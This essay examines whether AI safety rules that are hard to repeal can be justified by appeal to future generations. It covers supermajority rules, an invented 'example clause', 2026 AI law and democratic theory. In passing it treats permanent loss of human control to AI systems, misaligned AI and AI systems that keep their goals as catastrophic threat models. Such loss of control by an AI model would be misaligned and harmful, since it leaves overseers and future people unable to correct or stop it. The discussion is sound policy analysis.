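# Representation of future generations as a justification for entrenched AI safety rules

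## Entrenched rules, irreversible catastrophe and proxy representation

An entrenched rule is harder to repeal than an ordinary law, for instance because repeal needs two-thirds of the legislature. Many countries entrench basic rights and the structure of their government. A legislature could do the same with rules against an AI catastrophe. One defence of doing so appeals to the interests of people who cannot yet vote against a repeal, especially those not yet born. They would lose everything in a disaster that ended human life or human control over the world. Most of the writing behind this defence comes from democratic theory, constitutional theory and climate policy, and little of it is about AI.

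### Degrees of entrenchment

A legislature might require companies to get a regulator's approval before training a very capable AI system. It can protect that rule against change by later legislatures weakly, strongly or not at all.

An AI safety rule passed as an ordinary statute has no special protection, because the next majority can repeal it through the same process that passed it. That process may be slow (in the United States a repeal has to get through two chambers and then past the president), but it protects every other statute equally, so it does not count as entrenchment.

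A delay rule lets a bare majority repeal an entrenched rule, but only after a waiting period or a second vote held after an election. The majority still makes the final decision, and the delay gives opponents a chance to warn others.

A supermajority rule raises the number of votes needed for repeal. If repeal takes two-thirds of a 300-seat chamber, 101 members can keep a rule that the other 199 want gone. But if the two-thirds requirement is in an ordinary statute, a later majority may be able to repeal the requirement first and then the rule. To last, the requirement has to apply to its own repeal or be part of the constitution.

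A constitutional clause is hard to repeal, and it can also stop a government from violating it while it is in force. Iñigo González-Ricoy's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2016) identifies three features of clauses that aim to protect future people. They override ordinary statutes; legislators can amend them only by a harder route, such as a supermajority or a referendum; and a court or another independent body can usually enforce them. The paper gives a Chilean example of enforcement in which nobody had tried to repeal the clause. In 1997 Chile's Supreme Court struck down the government's approval of a $350 million project to log 270,000 hectares of forest in Tierra del Fuego. The court relied on the constitutional right to live in an environment free from contamination, which it read as protecting future generations as well as present ones.

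The strongest form of entrenchment is the unamendable clause, or perpetuity clause, which no majority can lawfully remove. Germany's constitution uses one to protect human dignity and the democratic order. Such clauses are rare, and González-Ricoy knew of none that served the interests of future generations.

A treaty constrains a legislature from outside because a state that ratifies it takes on a duty to other states. Parliament can often still repeal the domestic law, but the state must then either breach the treaty or withdraw on its terms. How much this deters repeal depends on the exit clause and on how the other parties would respond to a breach, so treaties vary in how firmly they entrench a rule.

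Nearly half of all written constitutions address the well-being of future generations, according to *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a Stimson Center policy brief by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo. Much of this constitutional language has little legal force. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, find that it ranges from symbolic phrases in preambles to rights that courts can enforce. The three areas of constitutional innovation they describe, ecology, public finances and climate, do not include AI.

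### The example clause

An invented rule makes the dispute concrete. No country has enacted it. Call it the example clause:

> No one may train or release an AI system above a set capability level without an approved safety case. Repeal of this clause requires two-thirds of the legislature in two successive parliaments.

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. The developer has to argue, with evidence, that the system will not cause serious harm, and a regulator then accepts or rejects the argument.

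Repeal requires a two-thirds supermajority and a delay, so a party that wins 60% of the seats at two consecutive elections cannot repeal the clause. A party that wins 70% can, but it must keep two-thirds through a general election, which could take several years with ordinary parliamentary terms. The repeal rule must also cover itself, for the reason given above. The clause is therefore much stronger than a statute but much weaker than a perpetuity clause.

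A government that dislikes the clause could weaken it without a repeal vote by raising the capability threshold or appointing a lenient regulator to approve safety cases. How much protection the two-thirds requirement gives therefore depends on who sets the threshold and who approves the safety cases.

### AI law in late 2026

None of the main AI rules and proposals of late 2026 has protection of this kind.

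The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the most comprehensive of them, and legislators have already amended it. The European Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 under the EU's "ordinary legislative procedure", according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July. Many of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply six days later. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

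The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist, so it would be unfair to say that the majority abandoned safety. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. The same amendment also banned AI tools that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which are closer to the systems that people fear could cause a catastrophe, has applied since August 2025. The episode is therefore some evidence for keeping AI rules easy to change, but it also shows how little prevents a majority from changing the Act's central duties. A single member state's parliament cannot repeal an EU regulation, so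 for that parliament the Act works like an unusually strict treaty.

In the United States, the White House Accord of September 2026 is not law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed that each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, with minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies can therefore stop complying without a later government having to repeal anything.

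The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, is the most drastic of the American proposals. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit such systems permanently, pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not passed. On 1 December Sanders was still asking the Senate for a pause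 and a ban, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders will try again in January with a Senate majority behind the effort. Even if the bill passed, the ban would not be entrenched, because a later Congress could repeal it.

Other bills come closer to the first half of the example clause. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious proposals before Congress in early December that would each create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. As a statute, it too would lack the second half of the clause, which makes repeal hard.

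On the same day in September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact, which covers AI governance. Neither is a treaty. Yusuf and colleagues observe that nobody had yet tried to connect the two.

### Which AI disasters are irreversible

An irreversible AI catastrophe is a disaster, caused by AI or by people using it, that later generations could not undo. Human extinction is the clearest case, since it leaves no later generations. The other standard case is a permanent loss of human control, in which people survive but can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that run their affairs.

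A harm is "irreversible" here if a whole society cannot recover from it. Most of the harm that AI law now addresses falls outside this definition, even when individuals suffer permanent losses. The high-risk list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs and decides who gets a loan. Errors in such software can ruin a person's life, and a surgical robot that fails can kill a patient. But society can still find the fault, pay compensation and change the rule, as it can after a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals for a week.

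Some catastrophes are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible in this sense. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with an AI system's help might kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors able to rebuild, in which case it would not be irreversible. A dictatorship that used AI for its policing and its army is even harder to classify. Past dictatorships have fallen, often because soldiers or officials stopped obeying. A regime that needed fewer of them might last much longer, though nobody knows whether it could last for ever.

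In *Representing future generations* (2010), the Harvard political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that democracies depend on informal norms that take a long time to grow, and that once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, it may be impossible to restore. His chief example of irreversible harm is the climate, and he does not discuss AI. If his point applies to AI, control could be lost gradually, without any single event that a safety case would have caught.

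Irreversibility matters to the argument about entrenchment because ordinary politics relies on later majorities to repair the mistakes of earlier ones, and they cannot repair an irreversible catastrophe.

### Authorisation and accountability

Democratic theory usually applies two tests to anyone who claims to represent others. The represented must have chosen the representative (authorisation), and they must be able to remove or sanction that person later (accountability). Members of parliament meet both tests through elections. A representative's mandate is the authority conferred by the people represented or by their elected agents. A judge appointed by an elected minister therefore has an indirect mandate.

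A proxy is a person or body that speaks or decides for people who cannot take part themselves, such as a child's guardian. The child did not choose the guardian, but the child exists, has needs that others can observe, and may one day take the guardian to court. Nobody can observe the needs of people not yet born or ask them to authorise a representative. They cannot hold their supposed representatives to account either, because, as Thompson points out, those representatives will be gone by the time they exist. Democracies have usually dealt with voiceless groups by giving them the vote, but people who do not yet exist cannot vote. Averchenkova and colleagues add that nobody can identify future people's interests with certainty, and that future people will probably disagree among themselves, as people do now.

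Thompson reviews two schemes for representing future generations. Andrew Dobson proposed a "proxy electorate" drawn from groups committed to environmental sustainability, whose members would have an extra vote to elect representatives of the future. Kristian Skagen Ekeli would give every citizen a second vote for such representatives, with the state deciding which parties may stand for those seats. In both schemes, only living people can choose or dismiss the representatives. Thompson objects that each scheme achieves a semblance of accountability by sacrificing something else that democrats value, equal votes in Dobson's case and free association in Ekeli's. He prefers trustees who answer to the requirements of their role and whose job is to keep future citizens able to decide for themselves. This requires less guesswork about what future people will want, but the accountability is weak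 because none of the people represented can enforce it.

The example clause's own proxies are the legislators who adopt it in the name of future people, the regulator who judges the safety cases and, years later, any minority of just over a third that keeps the clause in force against a majority that wants to repeal it. That minority's power to block repeal intensifies the old dispute, familiar from Jefferson and Madison, over whether one generation may bind the next. Some countries, among them Wales, Hungary and Israel, have gone further than relying on such proxies and set up offices to speak for future generations.

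Defenders of entrenched AI safety rules argue that future people have the most to lose from an irreversible catastrophe but cannot vote to prevent it, so a rule that a bare majority cannot repeal is a fair way to protect them. Critics of proxies reply that nobody has a mandate from the unborn, so claiming to speak for them cannot justify overruling existing voters. Others would leave future people out of the argument, because people already alive, including children, have enough at stake to justify strict rules. A fourth group would let proxies delay a repeal and make its supporters answer questions in public, but would leave the decision with the majority.

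## The case for protecting future people by entrenched rules

No single author makes the whole case for entrenching AI safety rules on behalf of future people. Its parts come from democratic theorists, writers on climate policy, and defenders of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future deserve great weight in present decisions. At its strongest, the combined argument runs like this:

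1. Decisions about dangerous AI gravely affect the basic interests of people who will live later.
2. Those people have no vote and no other way to influence the decisions.
3. Legislatures favour the people who can vote for them.
4. After an irreversible catastrophe, no later legislature can correct the mistake.
5. So some of the protection for future people must stand beyond the reach of a passing majority.

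### Who holds each premise

Writers on catastrophic risk accept premise 1. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024), in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, include AI among the emerging technologies that might one day kill a tenth of the world's population or do comparable damage. They consider the effects very uncertain but the probability of such a disaster too high to neglect. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention cases in which people survive. A dictator might use AI surveillance to stay in power for a very long time, or an extremely powerful AI system might keep its initial goals permanently. The premise fits these cases best, because later people would have to live with the result. Extinction raises the harder question of whether a disaster can harm people it prevents from being born.

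Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. *Enfranchising the future* (González-Ricoy and Rey 2019) quotes the Brundtland Commission's 1987 remark that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power". Foreigners cannot vote either, but *Constitutional Experiments* (Ekeli 2009) points out that they and their governments have at least some ways to influence another state's policy.

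Thompson and many others hold premise 3, though how well the evidence supports it is a separate question. Jones and colleagues add an economic reason for it. They expect governments to provide too little protection against global risks, because a country that reduces such a risk pays the full cost while the benefits go to the whole world, and largely to people not yet alive.

In support of premise 4, Porter and Gibbons observe in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to find out which political system copes with it best, so all the work has to be done beforehand.

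These four premises do not yet establish the conclusion, because they would equally support an ordinary statute, such as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose. The case for entrenchment rests on how often a majority gets the chance to repeal the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new parliament has a one-in-five chance of repealing the example clause if a bare majority is enough. Over ten parliaments, the chance of at least one repeal is about 89%. If a two-thirds requirement cuts the chance to 3% per parliament, the total falls to about 26%. A single repeal could allow the harm the clause is meant to prevent, if a developer trains a dangerous system before the next parliament restores the clause. Keeping a needless safety rule for ten or twenty years also does harm, for example by delaying new medicines, but a later supermajority can still repeal it.

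The same arithmetic would protect a bad rule just as well, so a defender needs a reason to trust the rule more than the majorities that will want to repeal it.

### The all-affected principle

González-Ricoy and Rey distinguish two grounds for representing future people. The first is justice, because living people have obligations to later ones and representation is a way to get them to meet those obligations. The second is democratic legitimacy, because a decision that leaves out people it affects is less democratic, whether or not including them would have changed the outcome.

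Ekeli argues from legitimacy, using the all-affected principle. In his version, people should be able to influence a binding decision, in person or through a representative, if it seriously affects their living conditions and life prospects. He treats this principle as prima facie, so weightier considerations can override it. Following the political theorist Ian Shapiro, he thinks people's claim to a say is strongest when their basic interests are at stake and others could dominate them. It follows that a decision that seriously affects future people is legitimate only if they are represented, provided that representing them is possible and desirable all things considered.

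This argument rests on a deliberative view of democracy. Under this view, a majority decision is legitimate only if everyone affected, or someone on their behalf, could first argue against the proposal in an open discussion.

The principle would clearly apply to a vote to repeal the example clause, since a permanent loss of human control would be the most complete form of domination. But the principle gives future people a claim to a voice, which the clause does not provide. A minority can block a repeal for any reason, such as a donor's interests or a grudge against the government, without mentioning future generations. Ekeli's own voting rules would let a minority force a delay or a referendum, after which a majority would decide. The principle also applies to the vote to adopt the clause, because the clause will affect future people, who have no say in that vote either. It therefore supports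 representing future people in both votes, but it does not support entrenchment.

The clause is easier to defend as a matter of justice than as representation, because a rule can protect future people without anyone speaking for them. But this defence no longer depends on representation, and it has to show that the rule does protect them.

### Democratic trusteeship

Thompson asks all living citizens and their representatives, not only special trustees, to protect future self-government by acting as trustees of the democratic process. The less demanding version of this principle adapts John Locke's condition on taking land from the commons: present citizens should leave their successors "enough and as good" democratic control as they have themselves. The more demanding version requires them to maximise their successors' control, up to the point where their own begins to shrink. Neither version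 refers to particular future individuals, so Thompson avoids the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a policy which seems to harm later people may also be the reason that those people, rather than others, exist.

The example clause's purpose fits this trust well, because people who had permanently lost control to AI systems could no longer run a democracy. The same argument would not justify an entrenched rule about AI and copyright.

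The repeal rule is harder to justify. Thompson would let earlier majorities constrain later ones only where the constraint makes a majority competent, by which he means able to express a settled and adequately informed judgement. Requiring two successive parliaments plausibly does this, since it separates a lasting opinion from a reaction to one election. The two-thirds requirement does not obviously do so, because the judgement of 60% of legislators can be as settled and well informed as that of 67%.

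Thompson also warns that entrenched constraints, such as constitutional prohibitions, can weaken later citizens by making it difficult to respond to social and technological change. The powers he sketches for official trustees, as "speculative gestures", include recommending a constitutional convention when a constitution has become outdated and, subject to court review, temporarily stopping a measure that unduly limits the discretion of future majorities. Such trustees might oppose the example clause if a legislature passed it.

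A defender could reply that the two-thirds requirement is worth a small loss of democratic control because a catastrophe would end that control entirely. That depends on how much the requirement lowers the risk, which Thompson's theory provides no way to determine. The theory does support special protection for future self-government and a delay before repeal.

### John and MacAskill's diagnosis and reforms

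John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), start from the causes of political short-termism, which they sort into three groups.

Epistemic causes concern what people know. A policy's effects are harder to predict the further off they are, so giving them less weight is partly rational. But people also respond more to vivid dangers than to statistical trends, and rely too heavily on the recent past. John and MacAskill suggest, for instance, that officials may have assumed the new coronavirus posed risks like those of SARS. Motivational causes include impatience, procrastination and loyalty to one's own family and community. Institutional causes include elections every few years, donors with short time horizons and budget forecasts that stop after a decade or less.

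One of the institutional causes bears directly on entrenchment. Governments lack strong ways to commit themselves, so voters who expect the next government to abandon a long-term policy have little reason to pay for it now. A clause that is hard to repeal would address this problem, yet three of the four reforms that John and MacAskill propose do not:

- Research institutions inside government would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. The US Congress once had something similar in its Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995.
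- A futures assembly of 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and paid perhaps as much as national legislators, would advise the government on behalf of future generations.
- Posterity impact statements would make the sponsors of a bill publish its long-term effects. In a strict version, legislators would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage.

Under these reforms, a government that wanted to repeal the example clause would have to publish the effects it expected on later generations, and an assembly of ordinary citizens might tell it to stop. The reforms give weight to concern for the future, but they do not entrench anything, because the government could still repeal the clause with a bare majority.

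The fourth reform would create a second legislative chamber devoted to future generations. Every law would need the chamber's consent. John and MacAskill suggest choosing members by lot, with some seats for experts, and setting their pensions decades later based on how their decisions had turned out. The chamber could block repeal of the clause. It could also agree to repeal once the clause had become pointless, whereas a two-thirds threshold would stay the same regardless of the evidence.

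They call this chamber speculative and see it as a project for the coming decades and centuries. They would begin with milder reforms, partly because a new government is less likely to repeal them. They take the fate of the commissioners for future generations in Hungary and Israel as a sign that institutions with vetoes are still too partisan to survive a change of government. The example clause is a new commitment mechanism, a category they list only among ideas for further research.

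### What constitutional protection adds

González-Ricoy's paper in the Intergenerational Justice Review makes the most direct argument for entrenchment. It identifies three benefits of giving constitutional status to provisions for future generations.

The first argument is that entrenchment checks electoral short-sightedness. Policies that help later generations usually cost money now, so a government facing an election is tempted to leave them to its successors. Constitutional status takes the final decision away from elected officials, or at least makes it harder for them to depart from the policy. The example clause fits this pattern if lifting it would bring investment before the next election, while any catastrophe would come much later. It fits less well if AI advances so fast that the danger falls within a single term, because voters would then have their own reasons to keep the clause.

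The second benefit is coordination. Everyone enjoys a safer environment, even those who did nothing to create it, so companies and public bodies are tempted to leave the effort to others. A constitutional goal can force free riders to contribute and reassure the willing that others will do the same, now and later. In AI, a developer that holds back a model to complete a safety case may lose customers to one that does not. An ordinary statute removes that advantage while it is in force. Entrenchment gives developers more confidence that the rule will still apply in five years, when research they begin today may produce a convincing safety case. However, a national constitution does not bind developers abroad.

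The third argument is that entrenchment sends a signal. A constitution that ranks future people's interests with basic rights makes their importance public, and the signal is credible because the protection requires sacrifices. Citizens also know the constitution better than statutes. González-Ricoy's example is the debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, which a layperson can monitor without understanding its long-run effects. The capability level in the example clause would be much harder to monitor. Regulators would have to measure it with technical tests and revise the tests as AI systems changed, so few citizens would notice if a government quietly raised the level.

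These benefits support entrenchment because each depends at least partly on the clause outlasting the government of the day. But part of the benefit also comes from the clause's priority over ordinary statutes and from the courts that enforce it. González-Ricoy describes the three reasons as merely pro tanto, meaning that they count in favour but can be outweighed. González-Ricoy also adopts the philosopher Allen Buchanan's idea that an institution's legitimacy depends on how badly people would fare without it. On this view, a grave enough danger can justify some loss of self-government. For the example clause, the relevant danger is whatever risk of catastrophe would remain if the same rule were an ordinary statute.

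### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Schmidt and Barrett examine a bolder argument, which they adapt from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. According to this argument, when the stakes are very high, good consequences largely outweigh other considerations, such as justice and legitimacy, in the choice of institutions. The stakes are very high when institutions significantly affect the long-term future, so good consequences should largely decide which of those institutions to have.

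The first step is that many people accept measures in a war or natural disaster that they would otherwise reject. The second step uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is at least 10^14, or 10,000 for every person now alive. On that figure, a rule that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such estimates with great caution.

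Both the estimate and its moral importance can be challenged. Some philosophers deny that it is good in itself to bring additional happy people into existence. Others deny that small harms to very many people can outweigh a large harm to one. The estimate also depends on the danger passing. If the yearly risk of extinction stays high, humanity will probably die out within a few thousand years anyway, and a clause that averts one disaster does far less good than estimated.

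Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the stakes can outweigh legitimacy. Another version holds that the stakes help determine whether a government's actions are legitimate. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that governments can legitimately use emergency powers when the danger is great enough, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate change may be such an emergency. Longtermists could say the same about AI, but Schmidt and Barrett doubt that this would persuade many theorists. Many accept that a state can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. Schmidt and Barrett add that a state in permanent emergency might lock in mistaken values or become a lasting tyranny, which longtermists have particular reason to fear.

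A legislature can adopt the example clause through the normal constitutional procedure without an emergency argument. Defenders need one years later, when 60% of legislators vote for repeal and lose because they fall short of two-thirds. A defender could then say that the stakes justify overruling them. But this stakes-sensitivity argument supports whatever lowers the risk most, whether or not that is entrenchment. It would justify an unamendable clause, or the suspension of elections, if either lowered the risk further. It would also count against the clause if the two-thirds requirement kept an outdated safety test in force after experts had devised a better one.

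### Existential risk in Rawls's original position

Porter and Gibbons begin from John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would choose in an "original position", where they do not know their place in society or which generation they belong to. He argued that they would insist on equal political liberty, which includes one vote per person and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons argue that people in this position would have reason to drop that requirement.

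People in the original position must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that raised its risk of extinction or permanent oppression, so existential risk would be among these people's greatest concerns. It would matter even if they thought only of their own lifetimes, since the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk over the next century at roughly one in six. They would also know general facts about politics, which Porter and Gibbons take to include the ignorance, irrationality and short-termism of democratic decision-making. They would therefore doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, and would have reason to permit experiments with liberal but undemocratic systems, such as ones that give more power to better-informed citizens.

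Porter and Gibbons present this as a significant but not conclusive reason, which could be outweighed by the importance of equal votes for other purposes, such as citizens' self-respect. AI plays only a small part in their argument. They use misaligned AI as an example of a risk that people cannot understand without technical knowledge, but they acknowledge that its status as an existential risk is controversial and rely on clearer cases, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

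They doubt that measures like the example clause, which restricts majorities far less than abolishing equal votes would, are enough. Existing democracies already have many constitutional limits on majorities, they say, and most do next to nothing about existential risk. Constitutional provisions and ombudsmen for future generations might make a democracy look further ahead, but without better-informed voters it might only replace ignorant short-term policy with ignorant long-term policy. The example clause partly meets this worry, because a regulator judges the safety cases. But legislators would still set the capability level, and the third of them who can block repeal need not know anything about AI.

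Porter and Gibbons set a very high standard when they ask whether democracy always minimises existential risk. The example clause could be worth having even if it only lowered the risk. Their preference for experiments is also hard to reconcile with the risk of irreversible harm, since a society that tries a worse political system may not survive to try another. Rawls's own theory allows a more modest step, because he accepted that a just constitution may limit majorities, for instance by requiring a supermajority, if this makes citizens' other liberties more secure. The example clause could meet that condition while every citizen kept an equal vote, but its defenders would have to show that the two-thirds requirement protects those liberties better than an ordinary statute would.

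## The objection that proxies have no mandate

Anyone who defends the example clause by appealing to representation, and not only to justice, claims that some person or body acts in future people's name. The democratic objection is that future people never gave anyone that job.

### Acting in someone else's name

González-Ricoy and Rey, following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, argue that representation adds attribution to ordinary protection, meaning that the representative's acts count as acts of the represented. When the US Congress passes a law, people say that Americans have acted through Congress. They do not say this of a guardian or an advocate, who may serve someone's interests well without that person having acted. On the traditional view, attribution requires authorisation or accountability, and some correspondence between the representative's acts and the interests of the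 represented.

Suppose 60% of legislators vote to repeal the example clause and the rest block the repeal on behalf of the people of 2150. Those people never asked for the block, and only living voters can remove the legislators who imposed it. Claiming to act for future generations therefore gives the minority no authority it did not already have.

The philosopher Anja Karnein adds a worry about abuse, which González-Ricoy and Rey take seriously. Future people cannot contradict those who claim to represent them, so someone can easily use that claim to advance their own agenda while neglecting their duties to contemporaries. For example, an AI developer whose model already has an approved safety case would profit from a rule that keeps competitors out, and could pay for a campaign to defend the rule in the name of future generations.

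### Legitimacy without authorisation

The Louvain philosopher Axel Gosseries accepts most of this objection. *What is Intergenerational Justice?* (Gosseries 2024), a summary of his book of the same name, advises caution about claims to represent future people or to act democratically towards them, because they cannot take part in today's votes and debates. According to the review *Axel Gosseries* (Weinbrenner 2024), the book calls present policies "a-legitimate" towards the future, which he considers a weaker charge than "illegitimate". The difference seems to be that an illegitimate policy fails a test it could have passed, whereas no policy could get the consent of people who do not yet exist. On this view, living people can at best be "benevolent dictators toward the future", so nobody should cite legitimacy towards the future as a reason for a policy.

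Gosseries holds that living people still have duties of justice, and he wants them to debate democratically what those duties are. A supporter of the example clause could therefore still say that justice forbids exposing later people to a catastrophe, but not that future people forbid the repeal. Opponents face the same restriction, because if every present policy is a-legitimate towards the future, then so are repealing the clause and never adopting it.

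The Swedish political theorist Ludvig Beckman thinks Gosseries asks too much. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025), he argues that a claim to represent people can sometimes be legitimate by democratic standards even if they never authorised it. A charity makes a similar claim when it speaks for refugees who did not elect it. But refugees, unlike future people, can protest if the charity misrepresents them.

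Beckman's other argument undercuts much of the support this one might give to proxies. He holds that democratic legitimacy is at issue only where some people govern others. In his view, governing people requires de facto authority over them, and imposing burdens on them is not enough. He thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have that authority over a later one. If he is right on both points, a proxy for the unborn might be legitimate, but democracy does not require one.

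In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries (2021) had reached a similar view about generations that never overlap. He argues that ruling people means both making rules for them and enforcing those rules. The dead cannot enforce anything, so living people can leave rules to those later generations but cannot rule them. His example is an Armenian law, passed today, that orders special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215. The Armenians of 2114 could abolish it.

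The example clause complicates this picture because it is meant to stop a bare majority from abolishing it. Even so, a minority of the legislators alive in 2150, not the legislators who adopted the clause, would enforce it against a majority of their contemporaries, with the help of the courts of that time. Jefferson raised the separate question of whether they would wrong that majority.

Michael Saward's account of representative claims leaves more room for proxies. On this account, representation begins when someone claims to an audience that a person or body stands for a group. Elections are only one way to support such a claim. Saward also distinguishes the claimant's portrayal of the group from the people themselves. This distinction is useful here because a commissioner for future generations necessarily works from a portrayal. Andrew Rehfeld, another theorist of representation, holds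 that somebody becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts them as one.

Some courts have recognised people as representatives of future generations. In the Philippines, a group of children represented by their parents asked the Supreme Court to make the government stop issuing logging licences. In 1993 the court found "no difficulty" in letting them sue for succeeding generations as well as their own. Rules the court issued in 2010 allow any Filipino citizen to bring an environmental case on behalf of generations yet unborn.

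Shared norms limit whom an audience can accept as a representative. *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature* (Lawrence, 2022) repeats Karnein's example of the World Trade Organization, whose members could recognise whoever controls a country's military as its representative, but not the manager of a convenience store near the UN headquarters. The example also exposes a weakness in the theory, because an audience can settle who counts as a representative without settling whether that person is a legitimate one. A general who has seized power may well represent the country at trade talks, but has no democratic mandate. Saward leaves the judgement of legitimacy to the people whom the claim is about, who in this case are future generations and do not yet exist.

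Future people cannot be asked whether they accept a representative, so Hyams (2022), in *Who should represent future generations in climate planning?*, proposes considering whether they would. The answer depends on how closely the representative resembles them in knowledge and experience, and on how motivated the representative is to act for them. Communities that climate change has already harmed do best on both criteria. There is no obvious counterpart to these communities for AI, since nobody has lived through a permanent loss of human control. People who have lived under a surveillance state may come closest, but their experience would have little bearing on extinction.

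These theories justify a voice more easily than a veto. A court that lets someone sue for the unborn only agrees to hear the argument, and the judges can still reject it if they chose the wrong spokesman, whereas a proxy with a veto decides the matter. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, favour an ombudsman partly because the office could not compel anyone. Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, distinguishes taking part in decisions about law and policy from determining the rules of the political framework. A proxy might give future people an imitation of taking part in those decisions, but the two-thirds requirement belongs to the framework, and only living legislators will have written it.

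### The substitution test

Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari press the objection further in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their target is Schmidt and Barrett, who think that a democracy can give great weight to the long-term future and remain a democracy. Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions able to do this would need five features:

- Permanence, so that voters cannot abolish them. Safety programmes take decades, and experts will not build careers in a body that might disappear after the next election.
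- Irreversibility, so that later governments cannot overturn their decisions. A council for future generations could survive for 50 years and achieve nothing if its recommendations never bound anyone.
- Authority based on expertise, with specialists in fields such as AI safety and population ethics making binding decisions.
- Insulation from popular pressure, for instance through a guaranteed budget and 20-year terms of office.
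- Temporal asymmetry, meaning that future people's interests prevail in a conflict, because there may be quadrillions of future people.

They then apply what they call the substitution test, replacing each of four features of democracy with its longtermist alternative and asking whether the result is still a democracy. The last column below applies their test to the example clause, which they do not discuss.

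| Feature of democracy | Meaning | Longtermist replacement | Under the example clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodicity | Officials must regularly seek a new mandate from citizens | Very long or lifetime appointments | Legislators still face elections |
| Reversibility | Later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Entrenched decisions | Repeal needs two-thirds, twice |
| Contemporaneity | Officials answer to the people they govern | Officials answer to their own idea of posterity's interests | Legislators answer to voters, but a minority of them can block repeal |
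| Openness | Citizens can keep choosing a different future | Experts fix the course | Legislators set the capability level, and other policy stays open |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare the test to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but if its wheels, transmission, steering and frame are replaced too, it is something else. By that reasoning, a single entrenched rule need not end democracy. The example clause substantially changes only one of the four features, and leaves citizens free to elect whom they like and to change almost every other law.

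On reversibility, however, Gregory and Maheshwari come close to objecting to any entrenchment. Their example is a constitutional amendment that requires a 90% supermajority to change AI safety protocols. In a 300-seat chamber, 31 members could then block a change that the other 269 supported. If the citizens of 2075 disagreed with the judgement of 2025, they would be stuck with it. Gregory and Maheshwari concede that the people of 2025 might be right about AI, and that the stakes might even justify undemocratic government, but they deny only that such an arrangement is democratic.

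They call a 90% requirement "effectively permanent", but don't say what threshold would make a rule reversible enough. Constitutional democracies already use supermajorities. An amendment to the US constitution normally needs two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Very few countries are democracies if every supermajority makes a rule irreversible. But if only nearly impossible thresholds do, the example clause is probably still democratic, though close enough to the limit that its defenders should not raise the threshold much.

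A reader's comment below the essay argues that the five features are not requirements, though a pure longtermist might wish for them. A long-term policy would still be valuable if a smaller supermajority, or even a bare majority, could change it. A campaigner for animal welfare might likewise want laws that 90% of voters could not repeal, and nobody concludes that animal welfare is incompatible with democracy. The commenter also suggests that a state could devote, say, 10% of its resources to the long term and decide about the rest in the usual way.

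The commenter seems right that the features are not all necessary. On the invented figures given earlier, a rule weaker than two-thirds would still be worth having even if it reduced the chance of a repeal within ten parliaments only to 50%. But Gregory and Maheshwari have identified a real temptation. If one repeal could lead to extinction, someone who cares only about that risk will always want a higher threshold, and needs another reason to stop at two-thirds.

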